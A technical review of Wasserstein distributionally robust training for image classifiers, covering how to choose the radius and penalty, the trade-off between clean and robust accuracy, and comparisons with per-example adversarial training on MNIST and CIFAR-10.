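In 2025, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned networks against order-2 attacks, tracked distributional robustness on 10,000 held-out images, and reported each network's results from the epoch where that robustness was highest. They measured adversarial accuracy with a 20-step version of the 2023 attack. A stronger attack can change which of two networks appears more robust, so a user who selects a radius this way should repeat the comparison with the two-stage attack before relying on it.

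## How large should the radius be to withstand an attack, and what does it cost in clean accuracy?

If an attack can move each input by at most ε, the natural starting radius is δ = ε, measured in the same norm. The Wasserstein ball then contains every such attack, whatever its order. At a finite order, it also contains attacks that move some inputs farther than ε, so this radius may be larger than the user needs.

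The budget has an upper limit because the label must still be correct after the perturbation. Sinha and colleagues point out that a large l∞ attack can make an image unrecognisable. In one test, they strengthened the attack on a handwritten 8 until their robust network misread it as a 3, and they judged such mistakes reasonable to the human eye. Training on that image with the label "8" would teach the network a false label. At a finite order, some images move much further than δ, so the images that moved most are worth checking for labels that no longer fit.

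### From a budget to a penalty

Many training methods take a penalty λ instead of a radius. For MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set

$$\lambda = 0.04\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|_2 = 0.04\times 9.21\approx 0.37.$$

The rule ties the penalty to the data, but it does not carry over to other pixel scales. Multiplying all pixel values by 255 multiplies every squared distance by 255², so λ must shrink by a factor of 255² to keep the adversary the same. Under the rule, λ instead grows by a factor of 255. Dividing a constant by the square of the mean norm gives a λ that scales correctly. For MNIST, λ = 31/9.21² gives the same 0.37. The penalty for moving an image by a tenth of the mean norm is then 0.31 units of loss.

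The attack budget itself gives a better starting value. With squared Euclidean cost, an adversary that starts at the original image and never accepts a lower penalised loss moves an image by d only if the loss rises by at least λd². Averaging over the data gives

$$\hat\delta\le\sqrt{\Delta L/\lambda},$$

where ΔL is the average rise in loss that the adversary causes. To reach δ = 0.5 while raising the loss by 1, λ can be at most 4. If the loss rises in a nearly straight line along the way, the transport cost uses up half of the rise, which suggests starting at λ = 2.

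The same bound can be used to check published pairings of λ and radius. On CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues train their Wasserstein methods at λ = 30 and the per-example method at an l2 bound of 0.5. The Wasserstein adversary would have to raise the average loss by 7.5 to move images as far, in root mean square, as the per-example adversary. A network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so with pixel values between 0 and 1, the λ = 30 adversary almost certainly moved the images less than 0.5.

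After a first training run, the user measures the achieved radius and adjusts λ. When λ is far above the curvature threshold, the radius is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so a user who got 0.3 at λ = 2 and wants 0.5 would try λ = 1.2 next. One adjustment is rarely enough, because the network also changes in response to the stronger adversary.

A more systematic search uses the duality bound, λδ² plus the average surrogate, which allows a fair comparison at a fixed δ between networks trained with different λ. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) search by bisection. They train a model at each candidate λ, evaluate the bound on validation data and narrow the interval until it is small enough. This search finds the penalty λ for a given radius δ, but it can't be used to choose δ, because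 the bound rises with δ for every network.

### Matching an average to a maximum

Sinha and colleagues set the bound for per-example training to their achieved radius, so $\varepsilon^2=\hat\delta^2$. But $\hat\delta^2$ is the transport cost averaged over images, whereas ε is the maximum movement for each image. If the penalised adversary moves 4 of 100 images by 2.5 and leaves the others alone, the average squared movement is 0.25, so ε = 0.5. The per-example adversary can then move all 100 images by up to 0.5, including the 96 that the penalised adversary left alone, but it can move the 4 vulnerable images only a fifth as far as before.

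Two adversaries with the same average movement can also do different amounts of damage. In the earlier example of two images with gradients of 1 and 3, a budget of 0.1 raised the average loss by 0.224 at order 2 but by only 0.200 at p = ∞. Per-example training would need ε = 0.112 to match the order-2 damage. Reporting the median, 95th percentile and maximum of the movements alongside δ̂ lets readers judge how close the two adversaries are.

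Matching radii across norms is also difficult. For per-example training in the l∞ norm, Sinha and colleagues set ε to the largest change to any pixel value, averaged over images. They note that this ε is relatively large because l2 adversaries tend to concentrate on some of the pixels. For example, an l2 movement of 0.5 on an MNIST image changes a single pixel by 0.5 if the adversary concentrates it, or all 784 pixels by 0.018 if it spreads it evenly. The l∞ adversary can change every pixel by ε.

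### The two ends of the range

Training with a very small radius, like training with a very large penalty, is close to ordinary training. When the radius is very large, the best defence is to ignore the input. A classifier that always gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, and no adversary can raise it. If the radius is so large that every more informative network has a worst-case loss above 2.30, robust training leads to this uninformative classifier. A robust training loss that settles near the logarithm of the number of classes is therefore a sign that the radius is too large or that the optimiser has failed.

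The inner search usually becomes unreliable before that. When Sinha and colleagues lowered the penalty λ on MNIST from 0.37 to 0.18, the share of training images for which the penalised loss was not strongly concave rose from 2% to over 10%. Lowering λ further may then add less robustness than the formula predicts, and the shortfall can't be detected from the computed loss.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy even with unlimited data

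Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, ask whether the trade-off would disappear with infinite data and unlimited computing power. They compare two quantities for each model: its ordinary expected loss, and its worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of order 2 around the true distribution. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model improves one of these without worsening the other. By minimising

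$$w\cdot(\text{ordinary loss})+(\text{worst-case loss})$$

for every weight w ≥ 0, they trace the curve of such models.

In linear regression with squared error and an l2 ground norm, the models on the curve have the form of ridge regression. They shrink the coefficients even though there is no sampling error to guard against. The case of uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 is simple enough to solve by hand. Let the true coefficient vector have length 1 and the noise have variance 1. The model with the lowest worst-case loss keeps the true direction and multiplies the coefficients by a factor k:

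| Radius δ | Worst-case loss of the ordinary model | Factor k | Ordinary loss of the robust model | Worst-case loss of the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.69 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

From δ = 0.71 upwards the robust model ignores its inputs altogether.

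The second row is typical of small radii. Robust training raises the ordinary loss by about 0.010 and lowers the worst-case loss by about 0.011. These two changes are nearly equal for any smooth loss with a single well-defined optimum. Moving a parameter by h from the ordinary optimum raises the ordinary loss by about Hh²/2, where H is the curvature in that parameter, and lowers the adversary's contribution by about δbh for some constant b. The worst-case loss is lowest at h = δb/H, where the ordinary loss has risen by δ²b²/(2H) and the worst-case loss has fallen by the same amount. In this setting, training with a small radius barely raises the ordinary loss, but it also gives little protection. At δ = 0.1 the adversary adds 0.21 to the loss, and retraining removes about a twentieth of that.

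The curve gets longer as δ grows, giving the user more points to choose from. With uncorrelated inputs, the losses depend on the true coefficients only through the length of the coefficient vector. Mehrabi and colleagues plot different curves for different dimensions, but this length grew with the dimension in their simulation, so the number of inputs matters less than their plots suggest. When the signal is stronger, it takes a larger δ to make the robust model ignore its inputs. With noise of variance 1, this happens at δ = 0.45 if the coefficient vector has length 0.5, and at δ = 0.89 if it has length 2.

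As the correlation between neighbouring inputs grows, the ordinary model's two losses stay the same, while both losses of the most robust model first rise and later fall.

### When the trade-off vanishes

Mehrabi and colleagues study linear classifiers for two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions centred at μ and −μ. If the features within each class are uncorrelated with equal variance and the ground norm is l2, the classifier with weights proportional to μ has both the lowest clean error and the lowest worst-case error at every radius. This is because the inputs' distances from the boundary have the same spread for every linear classifier, so only increasing the average distance can reduce either error.

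The l∞ norm brings the conflict back. Take two inputs with variance 1 and μ = (2, 0.5), and let the adversary have order 2 and δ = 0.5:

| Classifier | Clean error | Worst-case error, l∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to (2, 0.5) | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| First input only | 2.3% | 28.3% |

The second input carries a little information about the class, so dropping it lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points. But an l∞ adversary can shift both inputs by the full amount at once, so a classifier that uses the second input gives the adversary another way to change its prediction. In this example, whether there is a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the ground norm the user chooses.

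The published method for tracing the classification curves can miss parts of them. It uses a weighted sum, which Mehrabi and colleagues justify by stating incorrectly that the error rate is convex in the classifier's weights. Rescaling the weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so the error rate is not convex. Each point the method finds is still Pareto-optimal, and the result for the l2 norm does not depend on the convexity claim.

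Their closest case to a neural network is a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer. It learns a noisy quadratic function of 10 inputs, and its width ranges from 250 to 1,000 neurons. Wider networks had lower ordinary and worst-case losses, but the trade-off curve did not get shorter, so extra capacity does not remove the trade-off in this model. The calculation uses the first-order formula and trains only the last layer, so it provides little evidence about large radii or networks that learn their own features.

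### Density near the boundary

All these curves use order 2, so they don't reveal how the order affects the trade-off. For the error rate, the answer depends on how many examples lie close to the decision boundary, as the knapsack argument of Ho-Nguyen and Wright makes clear. Let f be the share of examples per unit of distance just on the correct side. The adversary flips everything closer than some distance t, and its budget runs out when

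$$\int_0^t s^p f\,ds=\frac{f\,t^{p+1}}{p+1}=\delta^p.$$

The error rate rises by ft, which works out at

$$(p+1)^{1/(p+1)}\,(f\delta)^{p/(p+1)}.$$

As p tends to ∞, this becomes fδ, the share of examples within δ of the boundary. If that share is 1% and the density stays about the same as far out as the adversary reaches, the error increases by 1 point at p = ∞, 6.7 points at p = 2 and 14 points at p = 1. Doubling δ doubles the increase at p = ∞ but raises it by only 59% at p = 2 and 41% at p = 1. When p is low, much of the increase occurs at small radii, so the lower part of the range needs a finer search.

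The formula also explains why robustness can reduce clean accuracy. Clean error is lowest when the boundary runs where the two classes are equally likely, and many examples may lie there. A classifier is more robust with a boundary through a sparser region, even if that puts a few more training images on the wrong side. If an empty region separates the classes, a boundary through it can be both accurate and robust. Sinha and colleagues built such a dataset, with one class inside a circle of radius 1.09, the other outside a circle of radius 1.84, and nothing in between. Every circular boundary in the gap has zero clean error, and the middle one also withstands every per-example attack up to 0.37. Because 70% of the points belong to the inner class, their Wasserstein training pushed the boundary outwards, away from the larger class.

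### What happens when the radius changes in practice

Few experiments vary only the radius. In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues train MNIST networks with a range of penalties and attack them all with the same adversary. Lowering the penalty brings diminishing gains in robustness, as one would expect if the inner search gets worse. Performance also degrades smoothly when the attacker is stronger than the training adversary, so slightly underestimating the attack budget does not make robustness collapse. The plots show stability and error under attack, but not clean accuracy at each penalty.

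The main CIFAR-10 studies of 2025 and 2026 do not fill the gap. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for a radius of 8/255. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the accuracy of their networks at λ = 30, along with one schedule that ends at that value. Neither comparison gives clean and robust accuracy at several Wasserstein radii with everything else fixed, so the results don't show how much clean accuracy is lost for a given gain in robust accuracy.

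The schedule is still informative. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues lower λ from 60 to 30 in five stages of ten epochs, keeping both the classifier and the convex network that plays the adversary from one stage to the next. The attacks use an l2 bound of 0.5:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% |
| λ = 30, 20 ascent steps | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% |
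| λ = 30, 50 ascent steps | 91.20% | 59.83% | 58.81% |
| λ from 60 to 30, 20 ascent steps | 91.48% | 59.94% | 58.92% |

Starting with a weak adversary improved robustness about as much as using 2.5 times as many ascent steps, and it did not lower clean accuracy. The 0.07-point difference in clean accuracy between the second and fourth rows is seven test images, too few to matter. The scheduled run, as described, also used a smaller adversary network than the run in the second row, so the schedule may not be the only difference.

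The second and third rows use the same penalty λ but different ascent steps. The network trained with the more thorough search is more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images, so the strength of the training adversary depends on the search as well as on λ.

The same paper does include a sweep with numbers, though for a control task. A policy has to balance a pole on a cart for up to 1,000 steps. During training the adversary changes the pole's mass and length, and a heavier pole, outside the training range, tests how well the policy copes. These are average numbers of steps:

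| Penalty λ | Independent ascent, original pole | Independent ascent, heavy pole | Convex network, original pole | Convex network, heavy pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 186 | 179 | 186 | 179 |
| 1 | 342 | 279 | 829 | 725 |
| 0.5 | 255 | 239 | 774 | 656 |
| 0.1 | 383 | 289 | 771 | 665 |

With independent ascent, the middle penalty is the worst of the three on both poles. With the convex network, the highest penalty (the weakest adversary) is the best. The paper's standard errors cover repeated rollouts and do not measure how much the results would vary if the policy were retrained, so part of this uneven pattern may be due to chance. Either way, a user who tries two penalties and extrapolates could easily change the penalty in the wrong direction.

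### Small and large radii in image reconstruction

The experiment by van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues uses the widest range of radii. Their network does not classify images but restores them: it receives a blurred MNIST digit y and has to recover the sharp digit x. The adversary may change the blurred measurement but not the sharp original, just as it may change an image but not its label in classification. For a network G whose output changes by at most K per unit of change in y, they prove that the worst-case squared error is at most

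$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|G(y)-x\|_2^2}+\delta K\Big)^2.$$

A larger δ thus favours a network with a smaller K, which reacts less to noise but also to fine detail.

They trained two fully connected networks on noise-free pairs, limiting the average squared movement to 10⁻⁶ for one and 10³ for the other. These limits correspond to radii of 0.001 and 31.6 in this report's notation. The larger radius is extreme, because two 28-by-28 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart.

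At low noise, the small-radius network restored the digits more accurately than the large-radius network and nearly matched a conventional network trained on noisy measurements. At high noise, the large-radius network did better, although its output was smoother. Both were less sensitive to small input changes than the conventional network, and the large-radius network was the least sensitive.

The pattern fits the theory, but two runs are not enough to locate the crossover or to rule out a radius in between that does better at both ends. The runs also searched for λ over different intervals and with different tolerances. The method uses the Sinkhorn distance, and the random noise it adds has a typical length of about 1.4 for a whole image, over a thousand times the smaller radius. The perturbed measurements therefore differ from the originals by much more than the nominal radius suggests.

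Classification shows a similar crossover. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity. At the mildest level, the ordinary network had 91.5% accuracy and the robust network, trained by independent ascent at λ = 30, had 87.1%. The ordinary network stayed ahead through level 4, but at level 5 it had 68.4% and the robust network had 69.7%.

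### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

Robust training does not always reduce clean accuracy. All the MNIST networks of Sinha and colleagues had at least 99% clean accuracy at the moderate penalty, and Goodfellow and colleagues even saw clean error fall with adversarial training. MNIST digits are easy to tell apart, so the decision boundary can move without misclassifying many of them. In an earlier version of the pole-balancing task, the robust policy of Sinha and colleagues lasted 400.0 steps with the original pole and 334 with a heavy one, compared with 399.7 and 150 for ordinary training. But episodes ended at 400 steps, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference with the original pole.

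Exceptions can also arise when data are limited. The curves of Mehrabi and colleagues assume infinite data, so they exclude any benefit from reduced overfitting. With a finite sample, shrinking the coefficients can lower the error on new clean data, as in the quantile regressions of Zhang and colleagues. However, the radius that minimizes this error may be far too small to stop an attacker.

On CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets, clean accuracy in the experiments of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fell from 93.1% to about 90% with independent ascent and to 91.4% with the convex network. The gap between the two methods suggests that part of the drop comes from poor training and not from an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. How much of the drop would remain with ideal training is unknown, because the theory covers only linear models and networks with a random first layer.

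### A procedure for choosing the radius

The steps below combine what these experiments and calculations support, though no study has tested the whole sequence.

1. State the threat before training. Fix the norm, the size of the budget and whether each image has its own budget or all images share one. Use this budget to test every network. Set aside validation images for the search and keep the test set for the end.

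2. Train an ordinary network and a per-example network at the stated budget. The first shows how much clean accuracy there is to lose, and the second shows what the simpler method achieves.

3. Pick a few training radii that include values below the budget, such as a quarter, a half, one and one and a half times its size. At order 1 or 2, add more small values.

4. For a penalised method, start at λ = ΔL/(2δ²) with a guess of 1 for ΔL. Train, measure the achieved radius over a large sample and multiply λ by the achieved radius divided by the target. Repeat until the two are close. Keep the architecture, the number of epochs and the number of ascent steps the same for all radii.

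5. Begin each run with a weaker adversary and strengthen it in stages. The evidence for this is a single comparison, but it adds no ascent steps.

6. Check the inner search on the finished network by running it again with more steps and several random starting points. If the penalised loss rises noticeably, the training adversary was weaker than its λ implies, and the network needs a better search before a lower penalty. Look at the images that moved furthest, and reduce the radius if their labels are no longer right.

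7. Record clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on the validation images. Use AutoAttack if each image has its own budget and the two-stage attack of Le and colleagues if the images share one. Do not rank the networks by cross-entropy, which can favour the less robust one.

8. Discard every network that another one beats on both scores. From the rest, take the most robust network whose clean accuracy is acceptable for the application. With 10,000 validation images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point, so repeat close contests with new random seeds. Then run the test set once.

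## Does it work better than per-example adversarial training?

In recent tests, the basic form of Wasserstein training, with a fixed penalty and plain gradient ascent, does no better than per-example training, but two modified forms do. Softening the limit on each image raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 4 points. A more elaborate search for the adversary raised it by 7 points, but training took six times as long, and the per-example network in that comparison looks weak. Wasserstein training compares more favourably when the attacker can spread one perturbation budget across all images, though few experiments cover that case.

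### Small and large attacks on handwritten digits

In 2017, Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST in five ways: ordinary training, their penalised method at λ ≈ 0.37, and three per-example methods (a single gradient step, several gradient steps, and PGD). They set the bound for the per-example methods to the achieved radius of the network trained with the penalised method. All five networks classified at least 99% of the clean test images correctly, so the useful comparison is their accuracy under attack.

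The attacks were PGD with l2 and l∞ bounds of various sizes. The penalised network did best against small attacks in both norms, although its training used only the l2 norm. It did worse than the per-example networks against large attacks, which is consistent with the method losing its guarantee at low λ.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how far a penalised adversary moved the test images. The distances differed by orders of magnitude between networks and were smallest for their own network. But that network had trained against the same adversary, so the test favoured it. They attribute its robustness to smaller gradients near the images, but small gradients can also make a gradient attack stall before it reaches a nearby error. The attacks took only 15 steps, and AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, appeared in 2020. The advantage against small attacks is therefore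 less certain than it seemed in 2017.

### Softening the limit on each image

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) tried the penalised method in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* but could not get reasonable performance from it. They instead started from the strongest per-example methods and relaxed the limit on how far each image can be perturbed.

Those methods differ in their loss. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the network's list of class probabilities, $p_k(x)$ the probability of class k, and ω the weight on robustness. The version of PGD training in this comparison minimises

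$$L(\theta;x,y)+\omega\max_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;x',y)$$

for each example. TRADES, from 2019, penalises a change in the prediction:

$$L(\theta;x,y)+\omega\max_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Only the first term uses the label. The second is zero whenever the network makes the same prediction for both images, even a wrong one. MART puts more weight on images that the network finds hard:

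$$-\log p_y(x)-\log\big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x)\big)+\omega\,(1-p_y(x))\max_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The robustness term has a tenth of its full weight when the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and eight tenths when that probability is 20%.

The usual Wasserstein problem cannot express TRADES or MART, because its loss depends on the perturbed image but not on the original. Bui and colleagues solve this by storing each image twice, as (x, x, y), and assigning an infinite transport cost to changing the second copy or the label. The adversary perturbs the first copy, and the loss compares the two.

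They then recover the per-example methods with a variant of the hard-threshold cost described earlier. This variant equals the distance up to ε and is infinite beyond it, so if the average cost may be at most ε, only the limit on each image matters.

For training they replace the infinite price with a steep one. With $d=\|x'-x\|_r$, the soft cost is

$$\hat c(x,x')=\begin{cases}d & \text{if } d<\varepsilon,\\ \varepsilon+(d-\varepsilon)/\tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

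A small τ makes the transport cost rise steeply beyond ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is 8/255 in the l∞ norm and the recommended τ is 4/255, so moving 1/255 beyond ε adds 64 times as much transport cost as moving 1/255 within it. The attack resembles PGD, but it pulls the image back towards the original instead of projecting it. After each batch, the algorithm raises λ if the average transport cost exceeds ε and lowers it otherwise.

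At τ = 1, the extra transport cost disappears and the ball becomes an ordinary order-1 Wasserstein ball with δ = ε. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 then drops to 68.7%. This fits the earlier finding that lowering the order without reducing the radius makes the adversary much stronger.

With the recommended τ, the soft limit improved accuracy under AutoAttack in every CIFAR-10 comparison. In the table, AWP is a per-example method that also perturbs the network's weights during training, and WideResNet-34-10 is the larger network.

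| Network and method | Clean, hard limit | Clean, soft limit | AutoAttack, hard limit | AutoAttack, soft limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, PGD | 86.4% | 86.4% | 42.5% | 44.8% |
| Smaller network, TRADES | 80.8% | 84.4% | 49.1% | 49.9% |
| Smaller network, MART | 81.9% | 80.1% | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, PGD | 84.93% | 84.60% | 52.12% | 52.98% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 85.70% | 84.93% | 53.82% | 54.45% |
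| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.57% | 85.51% | 53.91% | 54.40% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gains were 1.1 to 3.7 points. These comparisons are fairer than most because both versions use the same number of attack steps and the same ω. But the gains on the larger network are all below one point, which is comparable to the standard error of half a point, though testing both versions on the same images removes some of that noise. The smaller networks were tested with AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, where the standard error is 1.6 points. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

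Larger perturbations explain only a small part of the improvement. By the end of training, the adversary moved images by an average of 0.034 in the l∞ norm under the soft limit and 0.031 under the hard limit. Bui and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary PGD training at larger bounds. Accuracy under a PGD attack of 8/255 was 46.0% after training at 0.031, 46.7% at 0.034 and 44.9% at 0.037, compared with 48.9% for training with the soft limit.

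The same figures suggest that the adversary exceeded its nominal radius. Under the formula, moving an image by 0.034 costs about 0.2, six times the permitted average. This may be because the attack uses only the sign of the cost's gradient, which ignores how steeply the cost rises. In practice, the method resembles per-example adversarial training with a slightly flexible boundary, and its results provide little evidence about ordinary Wasserstein balls of order 1 or 2.

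The soft limit helped most on MNIST, when attacks were larger than those used in training. For networks trained at the standard l∞ size of 0.3, it raised accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.4 from 2.3% to 22.3% with PGD training and from 0.6% to 94.5% with TRADES. These gaps might shrink under stronger attack methods, because at size 0.3 the soft TRADES network had 96.9% accuracy under PGD but 92.2% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the benefit at larger attack sizes was much smaller, averaging 1.6 to 3.1 points.

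### Fine-tuning for a shared budget

Bai and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the distributional idea, because their training adversary and one of their test adversaries both have order 2. They fine-tuned five RobustBench networks that already withstood per-example attacks, for up to 20 epochs at δ = 8/255 in the l∞ norm. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning and names each network by its original authors or method.

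| Network | Extra data in original training | Clean | Pointwise | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | none | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | none | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal and co-authors, 2020 | real images | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui and co-authors, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
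| Wang and co-authors, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

For all five networks, accuracy at order 2 rose by 1.15 to 9.66 points and clean accuracy fell. Pointwise accuracy rose for the two networks that had trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell for the other three. Bai and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data explain this difference, since they used 40,000 of the original images, which is few compared with what the other three networks had already seen.

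The experiment has no control that received 20 more epochs of per-example training on the same 40,000 images, so the role of the order-2 adversary is unclear. Training against it could improve pointwise accuracy, because an order-2 ball contains every per-example attack of the same size, but so could the extra epochs or the small random change to the weights before fine-tuning.

The test also gave the new method an advantage, because the order-2 scores come from the same 20-step attack, with the same loss, that generated the training images. The gains still need checking against the stronger two-stage attack. The pointwise scores come from 20-step PGD rather than AutoAttack.

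The results also depended heavily on tuning, and each one in the table is the best of several settings. For the Gowal network, only one of eight settings improved order-2 accuracy. Fine-tuning every layer of the Cui network at the higher learning rate reduced its order-2 accuracy from 53% to 19%. Bai and colleagues chose the best epoch using 10,000 validation images from the CIFAR-10 training set, so at least the first two networks had already trained on those images.

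### Random noise and a stalled search

The study by Xu and Zhu, also from 2025, includes no per-example network, so it cannot rank the two approaches. It does reveal how much the inner search matters. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs at the equivalent of λ = 5 and repeated each run with five random seeds. Here are their average error rates, converted to accuracy:

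| Training | Clean | PGD, l∞ size 0.01 | PGD, l∞ size 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 27.5% | 9.3% |
| Fixed penalty, gradient ascent | 93.7% | 34.9% | 13.7% |
| Sinkhorn, dual formula | 85.9% | 69.8% | 60.3% |
| Ascent with noise | 87.9% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| Ascent with noise and birth-death steps | 88.9% | 74.8% | 65.9% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these attacks is 3.8/255, less than half the usual l∞ budget.

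The penalised method barely improved on ordinary training. Xu and Zhu attribute this to its reliance on concavity, which does not hold here, but the step size may also contribute. All methods took 20 inner steps of size 0.01, so gradient ascent could move an image by at most 0.2 times the length of the largest gradient along the way, and a confident network has very small gradients at most of its training images. The added noise does not depend on the gradient, and in a single step it has a typical l2 length of 3.9 for an image with 3,072 pixel values.

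The noisy methods thus trained on images that were far more distorted than those the penalised method used, which may also explain why they lost five to eight points of clean accuracy. Training a network on images with the same amount of plain random noise would show how much of the robustness came from the adversary.

A sweep of λ on MNIST also suggests that the search, not the penalty, limited how far the images moved. Reducing λ from 10 to 0.5 made the penalty on movement twenty times smaller, which should have made the training adversary much stronger. Yet the penalised method's error under an l∞ attack of 0.1 fell only from 13.5% to 12.9%.

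### Better searches for the adversary

In September 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared per-example training with several ways of solving the penalised problem. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and then with each robust method for another 50. The attacks had an l2 bound of 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 is a separately collected test set of similar photographs. The last column averages accuracy over all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

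| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 0.20% | 87.12% | 81.92% |
| Per-example, ε = 0.5 | 90.05% | 50.26% | 80.28% | 79.89% |
| Penalty, gradient ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 80.27% | 79.20% |
| Penalty, noise and birth-death steps | 91.03% | 50.37% | 81.24% | 81.10% |
| Penalty, unconstrained network as adversary | 89.46% | 44.27% | 80.01% | 77.26% |
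| Penalty, multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 82.23% | 83.23% |
| Penalty, convex network as adversary | 91.41% | 57.71% | 82.56% | 82.77% |

Replacing the per-example limit with a penalty did not help by itself. With gradient ascent, the penalised network was 1.4 points less accurate under AutoAttack than the per-example network. Accuracy improved with the two new searches, and the convex network gained 7.5 points under AutoAttack and 1.4 points on clean images. Its accuracy was 0.4 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, compared with 3.1 points for per-example training, so the gain is probably not just the result of gradients that are hard for PGD to use.

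Both new methods also did better than per-example training on the two sets of altered or newly collected images. On CIFAR-10.1, however, ordinary training still beat the best robust network by 4.6 points.

The set-up favoured per-example training in some ways. Its training bound matched the bound of the test attack, while the penalised methods all used λ = 30. The researchers do not explain in the appendix how they chose that penalty, and the earlier calculation suggests that it allowed average movements much smaller than 0.5. They did search over inner step sizes for each method and report the best result.

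Even so, the per-example network looks like a weak baseline. The leading RobustBench networks that Bai and colleagues attacked in 2023 averaged 75.78% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same l2 budget, 25 points above the per-example network in this comparison and 18 points above the best Wasserstein network. Larger networks and additional training data account for some of the gap, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were not trying to set a record. But the 7.5-point advantage of Wasserstein training may not hold against a well-tuned baseline.

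The inner attack may explain this. Sinha and colleagues used PGD with steps whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient. The 2026 version appears to use the raw gradient, since it differs from penalised ascent only in projecting images back into the ball. It takes 20 steps with a step size of at most 0.25, so an image can move the full 0.5 only if the gradient's length averages at least 0.1 over those steps. The initial gradient may be much smaller than that for an image the network classifies with 99% confidence. The per-example adversary may then have left many images well inside their bounds, which would also explain why its results were so similar to those of penalised ascent. Repeating the experiment with steps of fixed length would test this.

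The pole-balancing experiment produced the same pattern. At λ = 1, policies trained with per-example perturbations lasted an average of 345 steps with the original pole and 286 with the heavy one, almost the same as with penalised gradient ascent. Multi-start ascent reached 570 and 426 steps, still well short of the convex network. The adversary changes only two numbers in this experiment, so a global search is far easier than it would be over thousands of pixel values. The researchers set the per-example bound separately for each penalty, from 0.25 at λ = 1 to 0.75 at λ = 0.1, and the convex network performed best at every setting.

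### Training time

The methods compared in the 2026 results used very different amounts of computation. The table lists their training times beside those of Xu and Zhu, who used a laptop. The two columns are not on the same scale, so only ratios within a column are meaningful.

| Training | Xu and Zhu, seconds per epoch | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19 | not given |
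| Per-example | not tested | 659 |
| Penalty, gradient ascent | 195 | 1,320 |
| Penalty, noise and birth-death steps | 1,022 | 6,396 |
| Penalty, multi-start ascent | not tested | 3,612 |
| Penalty, convex network | not tested | 4,037 |
| Penalty, unconstrained network | not tested | 11,051 |

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe their figures as total training times in the main text but as times per epoch in the appendix. They are more plausible as totals, because an epoch of gradient ascent with the same type of network, batch size and number of steps took 195 seconds on the laptop and should not take 1,320 seconds on four data-centre GPUs.

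Training once against the convex network took as long as training six per-example networks. That time would also have been enough to train one per-example network with about six times as many attack steps, or with several random starting points for each image. A comparison at equal computing time would show whether the Wasserstein formulation helps or whether any sufficiently thorough attack would work as well. Bui and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their method adds little computing time to each attack step.

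Bai and colleagues' order-2 fine-tuning requires a different extra computation, an estimate of how to divide the budget. The estimate takes 4,000 gradients, which adds about 40% to the 10,240 gradients used to attack a batch of 512 images for 20 steps.

### Overfitting to the training attacks

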